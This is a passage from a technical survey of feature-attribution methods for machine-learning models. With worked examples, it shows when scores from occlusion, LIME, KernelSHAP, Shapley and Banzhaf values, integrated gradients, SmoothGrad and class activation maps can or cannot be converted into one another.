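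Attributions also depend on which input features are scored. Many transformers add a vector for each token's position to the token's own vector. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that in these models, the scores don't add up to the output if the positions' share is left out. Scoring the tokens alone therefore gives a different attribution from scoring the combined vectors, even under the same backward rule.

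Integrated gradients keeps its completeness in a transformer because it needs only a differentiable function and a baseline. *LIG* (2026) therefore applies integrated gradients to one module at a time, using completeness at each module in place of LRP's conservation rule. Chaining these scores through the network would still not generally reproduce integrated gradients for the whole model, for the same reason that DeepLIFT does not: each module averages over its own path, and the product of those averages is not the average along the path from the baseline to the input.

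## Conversions among methods that remove or perturb features

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all use the model's outputs on inputs with some features missing. They differ in which features they remove together and in how they turn the outputs into scores. Even when two methods use the same outputs, it may be impossible to calculate one method's scores from the other's, because each reduces many outputs to one number per feature and discards different information.

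### What it means for a feature to be absent

As before, $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. If $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $v(N)$ is the actual prediction and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output with every feature absent. Most models cannot run on part of an input, so a method has to put something in the gaps. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, catalogued how 26 explanation methods do this. Suppose a medical model uses only age and blood pressure, and the method removes the blood pressure of a 70-year-old patient:

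| Removal | What takes the place of the blood pressure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Zero, or the average blood pressure | Occlusion |
| Marginal | The blood pressures of random patients, with the outputs averaged | KernelSHAP, a regression method for SHAP values |
| Conditional | The blood pressures of other 70-year-olds, with the outputs averaged | SHAP as first defined |
| Retraining | Nothing, since a second model trained on age alone makes the prediction | IME, an early Shapley method |

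Covert and colleagues argue that some methods remove features only partly. Blurring an image region leaves large smooth objects such as mountains visible. For tabular data, LIME replaces a value with one from a different range, so the replacement still depends on the original.

### Interaction terms

The outputs $v(S)$ mix the effects of single features with the effects of combinations. To separate them, start with $m(\varnothing) = v(\varnothing)$ and give each larger set whatever its subsets have not already explained:

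$$m(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} m(T) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|} \, v(T)$$

For two features this is $m(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. Adding the terms for all subsets of $S$ gives back $v(S)$, so the $2^d$ terms and the $2^d$ outputs carry the same information.

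For the model $x_1 + 4x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with zero standing for absence, the outputs are $v(\{1\}) = 1$, $v(\{1,2\}) = 5$, $v(\{1,3\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2,3\}) = 8$. Every set without feature 1 gives 0. The terms are then $m(\{1\}) = 1$, $m(\{1,2\}) = 5 - 1 = 4$, $m(\{1,3\}) = 1 - 1 = 0$ and $m(\{1,2,3\}) = 8 - 1 - 4 = 3$. All other terms are 0, so the nonzero terms match the coefficients of the model.

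### How each method divides a term

When feature $i$ joins a set $S$, the output changes by the sum of all the terms that $i$ completes:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T \cup \{i\})$$

Occlusion measures this change once, with all the other features present. Every term that contains $i$ then counts in full.

A feature's Shapley value is the average change when it enters, over random orderings of the features. The term $m(S)$ takes effect when the last feature in $S$ enters. Each feature in $S$ is equally likely to be last, so each gets $m(S)/|S|$ from that term.

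The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of power in voting bodies, averages the change over all subsets of the other features, each with equal weight. Any other feature is present in half of these subsets, so all $|S| - 1$ partners are present together in a fraction $1/2^{|S|-1}$ of them. In symbols:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = \sum_{S \ni i} m(S), \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf}_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{2^{|S|-1}}$$

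The three rules give these scores in the example:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Shapley | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Banzhaf | 1 + 2 + 0.75 = 3.75 | 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 | 0.75 | 7.25 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the output's rise of 8. Occlusion counts the three-way term three times, and the Banzhaf values include only three quarters of it.

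Merging two features, such as neighboring pixels, produces a feature whose Banzhaf value is the sum of the two original values. In the example, merging features 2 and 3 gives a Banzhaf value of 3.5, which is 2.75 + 0.75. The merged feature's Shapley value is also 3.5, but the separate Shapley values add up to 4. The original Banzhaf values can be added this way for only one merger, because merging also changes the other features' values. Feature 1's Banzhaf value, for example, rises from 3.75 to 4.5.

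### What the scores leave undetermined

The additive model $8x_1 + 7x_2 + 3x_3$ has the same occlusion scores at (1, 1, 1) as the example, (8, 7, 3). It has no interactions to divide among the features, so its Shapley values are also (8, 7, 3), while the example's are (4, 3, 1). As with $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ earlier, the occlusion scores do not determine the Shapley values.

The same argument rules out a useful translator between any two of these rules. On an additive model all three give the same scores, and any list of numbers is the score list of some additive model. A translator that receives only the scores must therefore return every list unchanged to be correct on additive models, which makes it correct only where the two methods already agree. A better translator needs information beyond the scores or a class of models that excludes some additive ones.

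Adding the model's output as side information distinguishes the two models above, since the additive one outputs 18 and the original outputs 8. With only two features, the output and its baseline value are enough for an exact conversion. The sum of the occlusion scores exceeds the output's rise from baseline by the interaction term, so subtracting half of that excess from each score gives the Shapley values.

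This conversion no longer works with three features. The model $-2x_1 - 3x_2 + 3x_3 + 10x_1x_2$ has the same occlusion scores (8, 7, 3), output (8) and baseline output (0) as the original example. Its Shapley values are (3, 2, 3), so feature 3 ties for first, although it came last in the original example.

Even a conversion that only needs to get the ranking right can fail, because interactions can reverse the order of features. Suppose a risk score adds 3 points for fever and 4 points if the patient both coughs and sneezes, so that $m(\{1\}) = 3$ and $m(\{2,3\}) = 4$. For a patient with all three symptoms, the occlusion scores are (3, 4, 4) and the Shapley values are (3, 2, 2), so coughing ranks above fever under occlusion but below it under Shapley.

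Redundant features produce the opposite distortion, because their interaction term is negative. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, consider $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 2). Removing $x_1$ while $x_2$ is present doesn't change the output, so the occlusion score of $x_1$ is 0. But when $x_2$ is removed, $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1. The terms for $x_1$, $x_2$ and their interaction are 1, 2 and −1, and the Shapley values are (0.5, 1.5). An occlusion score of zero can therefore mean either that a feature is irrelevant or that it is redundant with another feature.

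### LIME and KernelSHAP as regressions

KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits an additive model to the outputs $v(S)$ by weighted least squares. The fit may also include a penalty on large coefficients or a constraint that forces it through particular points. Different settings give the rules above exactly:

| Weights on the sets of present features | Penalty | Constraint | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
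| Equal for all sets | None | None | Banzhaf |
| Equal for the full set and the sets missing one feature, zero elsewhere | None | None | Occlusion |
| The Shapley kernel | None | Exact fit at the empty set and the full set | Shapley |

KernelSHAP uses the last row. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights, called the Shapley kernel:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|} \, |S| \, (d - |S|)}$$

The formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, so their weights are infinite. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that these weights constrain the intercept to equal $v(\varnothing)$ and the coefficients to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. For ten features, the kernel gives a set of one or nine features a weight of 0.1 and a set of five about 0.0014.

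With three features, all six sets between the empty and the full one get the same weight, 1/3, so the constraints account for the whole difference between Shapley and Banzhaf. In the example, the unconstrained fit with equal weights has coefficients (3.75, 2.75, 0.75) and predicts 5.5 for the full set, where the true output is 8. The constrained fit has coefficients (4, 3, 1) and predicts 8. The sum of the unconstrained coefficients falls short of 8 by 8 − 7.25 = 0.75, and adding a third of this shortfall to each coefficient gives the constrained ones. This conversion works for every model with three features but not for every model with four, because a three-way term creates a gap between the Shapley and Banzhaf scores of its three members only, while an equal split would also credit the fourth feature.

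Both methods are regressions, but that is no evidence that they weigh interactions in a similar way. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) notes that every rule whose scores are linear in the outputs $v(S)$ comes from some least-squares problem.

The width of LIME's weighting function determines how fast the weight falls as more features are removed. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) examined the default weighting in LIME's popular implementation, without a regularization penalty. LIME gives Banzhaf values when the function is very wide and appears to give occlusion values when it is very narrow, though the evidence for the narrow limit is numerical.

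The cases in between have a simple description if each removed feature multiplies the weight by the same factor $q$. The least-squares coefficients are then weighted Banzhaf values, by a theorem of Marichal and Mathonet that *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) uses to explain models that match images with text. These values treat each of the other features as present with probability $p$ instead of one half, so feature $i$ receives $p^{|S|-1} m(S)$ from each term. Here $p = 1/(1 + q)$. The scores in the three-feature example are

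$$(1 + 4p + 3p^2, \;\; 4p + 3p^2, \;\; 3p^2)$$

When $q = 1$, LIME gives nearby sets no extra weight, $p$ is 1/2, and the scores are Banzhaf values. As $q$ falls toward 0, $p$ rises toward 1 and the scores approach those from occlusion. At $q = 1/4$ they are (6.12, 5.12, 1.92). So two LIME runs that differ only in $q$ can disagree as much as two separately named methods.

LIME's default ridge penalty discourages large squared coefficients. Under these weights, it shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor, so anyone who knows the penalty and the weights can undo the shrinkage. A lasso penalty, which acts on absolute values, sets small coefficients to exactly zero, so no one can recover their original values.

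*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) notes that LIME for tabular data differs from KernelSHAP mainly in its weights and its use of discretized features. LIME divides each feature's range into bins (by default, four with equal shares of the data) and records whether a sampled value falls into the same bin as the original. The coefficient for a patient's age might therefore describe the effect of being between 50 and 63.

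Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the coefficients LIME gives for a linear model. They sampled from a normal distribution, left out the penalty and weighted samples by their distance from the input. As the number of samples grows, a feature's coefficient approaches its slope in the model times the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the input's bin and its weighted average outside. Someone who knows the bins, the weights and the sampling distribution can divide the coefficient by that difference to recover the slope, then multiply by the feature's distance from its mean to get the SHAP value for independent features. But for some widths of the weighting function the two averages are equal, so the coefficient is 0 whatever the slope, and the SHAP value can't be recovered. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that an important feature can disappear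 from an explanation in this way.

### When conversion is exact

If the model is additive in the features that the method removes, every rule above returns $m(\{i\})$, so no conversion is needed. If the model also has interactions between pairs of features but not among larger groups, Shapley and Banzhaf still agree, because both split each pair's term equally between its two features. Occlusion gives different values, but combining it with a second simple method corrects the difference.

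The method that adds each feature alone to an otherwise empty input records $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. This score includes the feature's own term and no part of any interaction, whereas the occlusion score also includes the whole of every interaction the feature is part of. If the model has no interactions among three or more features, the average of the two scores is the Shapley value. Computing both scores for all $d$ features takes about $2d$ model outputs, instead of the $2^d$ used by the general Shapley formula.

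Adding the Banzhaf value extends the range:

$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{6} \big( \text{alone}_i + 4\,\text{Banzhaf}_i + \text{occlusion}_i \big)$$

For feature 1 of the example, this is (1 + 15 + 8)/6 = 4. The formula is exact if no interaction involves more than four features. In a five-way interaction, it would give each feature a share of 0.208 instead of 0.2. The formula works because the Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over $p$ from 0 to 1. The three methods correspond to $p = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$, and Simpson's rule, a standard formula for averaging a curve from three points, is exact for polynomials up to degree three. Unlike the shorter formula for pairs, this one saves no computation if the Banzhaf values have to be calculated from scratch.

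Scores from RISE, a method for images, can be converted into Banzhaf values for any model. RISE removes each feature at random, with probability one half in the original experiments, and scores a feature by the average output over the sets that include it. Covert and colleagues point out that the Banzhaf value is this score minus the average output over the sets that exclude the feature. At that probability, the overall average output lies halfway between the two averages, so the Banzhaf value is twice the difference between the RISE score and the overall average. In the example, the RISE scores are (3.75, 3.25, 2.25) and the overall average is 1.875, which gives Banzhaf values of (3.75, 2.75, 0.75). The conversion therefore requires only one extra number per prediction, and it preserves the ranking of the features.

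Each of these rules is a weighted sum of the interaction terms, so keeping all the terms makes every conversion between rules possible. With 20 features there are about a million terms, but only 211 of them involve two features or fewer. Gevaert and Saeys suggest modeling only the low-order terms, which gives good approximations if larger groups of features interact little. Their earlier algorithm, PDD-SHAP, does this for Shapley values.

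Storing the model's outputs instead of the scores works equally well if the outputs cover all the subsets. If they cover only a sample, one can still refit a LIME run with KernelSHAP's weights and constraints, but the result will have sampling noise, and the sample may be badly suited to the new weights. For 20 features, sets of one or 19 features carry about 30 percent of the Shapley kernel's total weight. If LIME removes each feature with probability one half, fewer than one in 25 runs of 1,000 samples would include any such set. Occlusion's stored outputs are even less useful because they don't show what happens when two features are missing together.

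### Removing features in different ways

So far the methods have shared the same $v(S)$. If they remove features differently, the terms themselves change, and agreeing on how to divide them is not enough. A simple case is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ when the two features have mean zero and are always equal in the data. Gevaert and Saeys use this model to show that conditional removal can create interactions that the model does not contain. At the input (1, 1), the two kinds of removal give:

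| Removal | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

Under conditional removal, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so feature 2 gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. The two features look redundant, with an interaction term of −1. The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$ has the same conditional outputs, but its marginal Shapley values are (0, 1). Conditional Shapley values therefore cannot be converted into marginal ones, even by someone who knows the data distribution. The choice between them depends on whether the reader wants to know which features the model uses or which features carry information about its output.

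Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions of $v$ agree when the features are independent. When features are correlated, scores for the same prediction can differ even within one tool. TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees, offers two ways of removing features, and the scores can depend on which one the user chooses.

Shapley values for fixed baselines can, however, be converted exactly into marginal Shapley values by averaging them, with one baseline for each row of the reference data. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) give (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), as they did for integrated gradients. If the reference data consists of those two rows, the marginal Shapley values are (0.25, 0.75). The separate explanations can't be recovered from the average, so this conversion works in only one direction.

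The choice of output matters for the same reason. Suppose a model's output is 1 with no features present, 2 with either feature alone and 4 with both. The interaction term is 1, the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5), and occlusion gives (2, 2). In base-2 logarithms, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the interaction disappears and both methods give (1, 1). Attributions for probabilities and for log-odds can differ in this way even when the model, removal method and dividing rule are the same.

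Averaging is again an exception. Covert and colleagues describe LossSHAP, which explains the model's error on one prediction, and SAGE, which explains its error over a whole dataset. A feature's SAGE score is the average of its LossSHAP scores over the dataset, because averaging commutes with a weighted sum.

### The functional-decomposition framework

Gevaert and Saeys put these results into a general framework. They define a removal-based attribution method by which behavior of the model it explains, how it removes features, and which fixed coefficients it uses to combine the results. This definition covers occlusion, SHAP and RISE, as well as methods that measure a feature's value for training a model.

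The framework treats the interaction terms as functions of the input. A functional decomposition writes the model as a sum of functions, one for each set of features, where each function depends only on the features in its set. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every way of removing features produces such a decomposition, through the formula for $m(S)$ above, and that every such decomposition comes from some way of removing features. So choosing how to remove features is equivalent to choosing what counts as an interaction.

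They also prove that every removal-based method, including those not designed with game theory in mind, is a weighted sum of the outputs $v(S)$ for the behavior it explains. Some of these methods are internally consistent, meaning that a feature whose removal never changes the output gets a score of zero. For an internally consistent method that explains the model's output directly, the score of feature $i$ is a weighted sum of the terms that contain $i$. Occlusion, Shapley and Banzhaf are special cases. RISE is not internally consistent because it gives an irrelevant feature the average output over all sets.

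These theorems show that if two internally consistent methods explain the same output and remove features in the same way, they differ only in the weights they give the interaction terms. The theorems do not provide a way to convert one method's scores into the other's, because they do not show how to recover the terms from the scores. With three features, that already means finding seven unknowns from three numbers.

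Whether LIME fits the framework depends on the version. The proof for tabular data assumes that LIME replaces removed features with a baseline value, but the default implementation draws replacement values from other bins. The proof also requires the scores to be linear in the model's outputs, which rules out a lasso penalty. Gevaert and Saeys do not guarantee that the image version fits, because it divides each image into a different set of patches.

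Integrated gradients falls outside the framework. Its path runs through inputs where every feature is partly present, and knowing the model's output for every combination of kept and removed features isn't enough to determine its output on those inputs.

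## Conversions between gradient and perturbation methods

Gradient and perturbation methods use overlapping information, because one can estimate a model's gradient at an input from enough outputs near it. This is why SmoothGrad, a gradient method, gives the same scores as one variant of LIME, a perturbation method. Other pairs of gradient and perturbation methods agree only for restricted classes of models, or only approximately.

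### SmoothGrad and C-LIME

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. C-LIME (Continuous LIME) draws the same kind of copies and fits a linear function to the model's outputs on them by least squares. It doesn't switch features off or use LIME's bins and penalty. It also drops LIME's distance weights, because Gaussian noise already places most copies near the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two methods agree in expectation if they use the same Gaussian noise.

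With one feature the proof is short. Let $a$ be a noisy copy of $x$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The slope of the best linear fit is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input:

$$w = \frac{\text{Cov}(a, f(a))}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a - x)\, f(a)]}{\sigma^2}$$

The Gaussian density $p$ has the derivative $p'(a) = -\frac{a - x}{\sigma^2}\, p(a)$, so integration by parts turns the average gradient into the same expression:

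$$\mathbb{E}[f'(a)] = \int f'(a)\, p(a)\, da = -\int f(a)\, p'(a)\, da = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a - x)\, f(a)]}{\sigma^2}$$

Statisticians call this Stein's lemma. With several features and any invertible noise covariance $\Sigma$, both methods return $\Sigma^{-1}\,\text{Cov}(a, f(a))$.

For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 1$, the average of $3a^2$ is 3(1 + 1) = 6, and the covariance of $a$ and $a^3$ is also 6. The plain gradient is 3, so what the two methods measure depends on the noise level. Scores at one noise level do not determine scores at another. The function $6x$ also scores 6 at $\sigma = 1$, but as the noise shrinks to zero, its score stays at 6 while the score of $x^3$ falls to 3.

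The noise has to be Gaussian for the average gradient to equal the slope of the best linear fit. For example, if the noisy copies of the input $x = 0$ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average gradient of $x^3$ is 1, but the slope of the best linear fit is 0.6.

The model must also have no jumps, a condition missing from the lemma as Agarwal and colleagues quote it. For example, a function that steps from 0 to 1 exactly at the input has a gradient of 0 at every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad returns 0, whereas C-LIME returns about 0.40 for $\sigma = 1$. Decision trees and random forests consist entirely of such steps. ReLU networks have kinks but no jumps, so the result applies to them.

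When the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ on every feature, a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the coefficients multiplies all of C-LIME's scores by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)$, so dividing by that factor restores them.

The equality holds for expected scores, so actual runs differ by sampling error. To bring SmoothGrad within $\varepsilon$ of its expected value with probability $1 - \delta$, Agarwal and colleagues require

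$$n \geq C \left( \frac{G}{\varepsilon} \right)^2 \ln \frac{d}{\delta}$$

copies, where $G$ is the gradient's greatest possible length and $C$ is an unspecified constant. For C-LIME, with outputs between −1 and 1, they require

$$n \geq \frac{C \, d \, \ln(d/\delta)}{\min\!\big(\varepsilon\sigma^2,\; \varepsilon\sigma^3/\|x\|,\; \|x\|,\; 1/\sigma^2\big)^2}$$

Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of perturbed copies SmoothGrad needs. C-LIME's bound has an extra factor of $d$ and grows very fast as the noise shrinks. Once the $\sigma^3$ term is the smallest, halving $\sigma$ multiplies the bound by 64. The proof also has a gap because it fits a line through the origin without first centering the copies on the input. For the constant function $f(x) = 1$ at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 1$, such a line has a slope of 1/2, but SmoothGrad gives 0. Including an intercept avoids this problem when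 using C-LIME in place of SmoothGrad.

In experiments, the methods converged much sooner than the bounds suggest. Agarwal and colleagues trained two-layer networks on simulated points, the finances of 10,503 Polish companies and 12,330 online shopping sessions. With $\sigma = 1$, about 100 copies were enough to make the two sets of scores nearly equal on all three datasets. Smaller noise sped up convergence, contrary to the bound, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect this is because their analysis covers the worst case. SmoothGrad also converged faster than C-LIME.

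These models had at most 15 features. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. A least-squares fit without a penalty needs at least that many copies to have a unique solution, while SmoothGrad gets a slope for every feature from each copy.

### Eight methods as local approximations

C-LIME and SmoothGrad both describe the linear function that best imitates the model near the input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this description to eight methods. In their framework, called local function approximation, an explanation is the simple model $g$ that minimizes an average loss:

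$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a class of simple models, $\xi$ is random noise that moves the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is its distribution, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. All eight methods use linear models, and the scores are the coefficients. The methods differ in the other choices:

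| Method | Inputs examined | Noise | Quantity matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus noise | Gaussian | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus noise | Gaussian | Gradients |
| Gradient | Input plus noise | Gaussian, shrinking to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Input times one number | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Input times one number | Uniform from $a$ to 1, with $a$ approaching 1 | Gradients |
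| LIME | Features on or off | LIME's weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features on or off | Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature off at a time | Equal weights | Drops in output |

For methods that match gradients, the best-fitting linear model has the average gradient as its coefficients, because the mean of a set of gradients is the vector with the smallest average squared distance from them. Where the noise multiplies the input, the framework differentiates with respect to the multiplier, which introduces the factor $x_i$. Any method that averages gradients would fit this scheme, so belonging to the framework is weak evidence that two methods resemble each other.

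For linear models with a zero baseline, the eight methods fall into two groups. C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the gradient return each weight $w_i$, which measures sensitivity, and the other five return $w_i x_i$, which measures contribution. Each group contains both gradient and perturbation methods. As in the investment example, multiplying a sensitivity score by the input converts it into a contribution score.

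The conversion fails for curved models. Han and colleagues use sine functions to show what on/off perturbations can miss. Both $\sin(\pi x)$ and $\sin(2\pi x)$ output 0 at $x = 1$ and with the feature off. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion therefore give 0 for both, but the gradients at $x = 1$ are $-\pi$ and $2\pi$, so no translator could recover them from the on/off scores.

Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest possible worst-case error, over all inputs, in approximating $f$ with a simple model from the class $\mathcal{G}$. However well an explanation fits its own neighborhood, some other neighborhood contains a point where its error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof uses a line from the original input to the input where the explanation's error is largest. For $f(x) = x^2$ between −1 and 1, the best linear approximation is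 the constant 1/2, whose largest error is 1/2. The tangent at 0 is the constant 0, which is nearly exact close to 0 but off by 1 at the ends.

This theorem concerns how well an explanation predicts the model, and it does not rule out converting one explanation into another. If the model is known to have the form $c x^2$ with $c$ unknown, its slope at $x = 1$ is $2c$, and half of that slope is the feature's contribution relative to a zero baseline. The tangent at $x = 1$ predicts distant outputs badly, but its slope is enough to compute the contribution.

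Han and colleagues tested the framework on two datasets, one on life expectancy in 193 countries with 20 features and one on home equity credit applications with 24 features. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic model and neural networks with three, five and eight hidden layers, then explained 100 test predictions. Standard implementations of seven methods gave scores very close to those from the framework's corresponding fits. On the networks, SmoothGrad resembled the gradient, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input resembled one another, as expected from the linear case.

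However, the networks were probably close to linear. Their mean squared test error on life expectancy was about 0.000082, compared with 0.000098 for linear regression, and their accuracy on credit was 75 percent, compared with 74 percent for logistic regression. The grouping may be much looser for models that gain more from nonlinearity.

A further experiment altered the lowest-scoring features and measured how much the prediction changed. Which methods were best at finding unimportant features depended on the type of alteration. The five contribution methods were best when the experiment set features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient were best when it added Gaussian noise.

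*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* excludes LRP and DeepLIFT from its framework because they can give different scores to two networks with identical outputs. It also excludes unsigned gradients, since a fit to absolute values cannot recover a negative weight. Excluding LRP entirely is too strict, because in ReLU networks ε-LRP equals gradient × input, which the framework includes.

### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

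In the earlier comparison, integrated gradients and Shapley values both gave (1/2, 1/2) for $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. For $x_1^2 x_2$, integrated gradients gives (2/3, 1/3), while the Shapley values remain (1/2, 1/2).

The two methods differ because they take different paths from baseline to input. Integrated gradients raises both features together, so at stage $t$ each has the value $t$. For $x_1^2 x_2$, the slope in $x_1$ is then $2 x_1 x_2 = 2t^2$, and the slope in $x_2$ is $x_1^2 = t^2$. Averaged over $t$ from 0 to 1, these give 2/3 and 1/3. Shapley values raise one feature all the way before starting on the next, so they depend only on the outputs with each feature fully on or fully off, which are the same for $x_1^2 x_2$ as for $x_1 x_2$.

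No translator can turn Shapley values into integrated gradients, because $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ have the same Shapley values, (1/2, 1/2), but different integrated gradients. The reverse conversion is also impossible. The additive function $\frac{2}{3}x_1 + \frac{1}{3}x_2$ has the same integrated gradients as $x_1^2 x_2$, (2/3, 1/3), but its Shapley values are (2/3, 1/3).

Yet the Shapley value is also an integrated gradient, but of a different function. Let $F(p_1, \dots, p_d)$ be the expected output when each feature $i$ is independently present with probability $p_i$. The partial derivatives of $F$ where all the probabilities equal $p$ are the weighted Banzhaf values from the discussion of LIME, and averaging them over $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values. The two methods therefore differ in how they make a feature halfway present. Integrated gradients moves the feature halfway from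 its baseline value to its actual value, while the Shapley value includes the whole feature with probability 1/2.

If the model is linear in each feature separately, the two meanings coincide, because the output at the average input equals the average output. Integrated gradients then equals the Shapley values for the same fixed baseline. The earlier model $x_1 + 4x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$ is linear in each feature, so integrated gradients also gives (4, 3, 1). For such a model with many features, computing at most a few hundred gradients replaces computing an exponential number of outputs.

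Two methods can agree on a single prediction even when this property does not hold. For the network $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give attributions of (1.5, −0.5) at (3, 1). At (4, 1), integrated gradients gives (2.67, −0.67), while the Shapley values are (2.5, −0.5).

### Fourteen methods as divisions of Taylor terms

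The difference between $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ is one of degree, the power to which each feature appears. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, build a general account on this. They expand the model around the baseline as a Taylor series, a sum of terms of the form

$$I(\kappa) = \frac{1}{\kappa_1! \cdots \kappa_d!} \; \frac{\partial^{\kappa_1 + \dots + \kappa_d} f(x')}{\partial x_1^{\kappa_1} \cdots \partial x_d^{\kappa_d}} \; \prod_i (x_i - x'_i)^{\kappa_i}$$

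where $\kappa_i$ is the degree of feature $i$. A term with one feature is an independent effect, and a term with several is an interaction effect. Deng and colleagues prove that the interaction effects for a set $S$ add up to the term $m(S)$ that removal methods divide. The Taylor terms are thus a finer breakdown of the same quantities.

Suppose that a term has $s$ features and total degree $k$. The methods give feature $i$ these shares:

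| Method | Share of the term | Scores for $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Shapley values | $1/s$ | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Integrated gradients | $\kappa_i/k$ | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Gradient × input, zero baseline | $\kappa_i$ | (2, 1) |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on every term whose features all have the same degree. They therefore agree on all quadratic models, where the only interactions are products of two features.

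Under gradient × input, feature $i$'s share of a term is the term's derivative with respect to $x_i$, multiplied by $x_i$. Deng and colleagues describe the method as keeping only a first-order independent effect, but their formula uses the slope at the input, so it describes the tangent there and not the model's expansion around the baseline. For example, the expansion of $x_1 x_2$ around zero has no first-order terms, yet gradient × input gives (1, 1) at the input (1, 1).

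The other ten methods include Grad-CAM, six backward rules, and variants of occlusion and integrated gradients that average over several baselines. For the backward rules other than ε-LRP, the theorems cover only one layer at a time. Within a single layer, DeepLIFT has the same shares as integrated gradients, but the two can differ in a network with several layers, as the earlier ReLU example showed.

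Deng and colleagues also propose principles for a faithful method. It should account for nearly the whole expansion, give no credit to features outside an interaction and distribute each effect completely. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy these principles, so the principles do not determine whether (2/3, 1/3) or (1/2, 1/2) is the correct attribution for $x_1^2 x_2$.

To check the formulas, Deng and colleagues computed seven methods' scores for handwritten digits twice, once directly and once from Taylor terms of degree one and two. The two versions differed by at most 0.16 percent for quadratic models. For a three-layer sigmoid network, they differed by 0.82 percent for integrated gradients, 1.18 percent for Shapley values and up to 2.69 percent for the other methods. The baseline in this test was the input plus a small random perturbation, so errors could be much larger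 for a distant baseline, such as a black image. ReLU networks have no Taylor expansion across their kinks, and Deng and colleagues treat them only through smooth approximations.

### Class activation maps as approximate Shapley values

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are class activation map (CAM) methods, which build a heatmap from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) interprets them as Shapley values computed from a shortened Taylor series. The players in the Shapley game are the positions in the layer, and removing a position means setting its value to zero in every feature map.

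Cai replaces the rest of the network with its tangent at the actual feature values. Adding position $j$ then changes the output by the same amount whichever other positions are present:

$$\phi_j = \sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial A^i_j} \, A^i_j$$

Here $A^i_j$ is the value of feature map $i$ at position $j$, and $U$ is the output being explained. This is HiResCAM before it sets negative scores to zero. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over positions. The averaging changes nothing if the layer feeds directly into global average pooling, because the gradient is then the same at every position in a feature map.

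The derivation does not single out Shapley values. A tangent has no interactions, so occlusion and Banzhaf values would give the same formula. To include interactions between pairs of positions, Cai adds the second-order terms, which replace the gradient with

$$\nabla U - \tfrac{1}{2} H A$$

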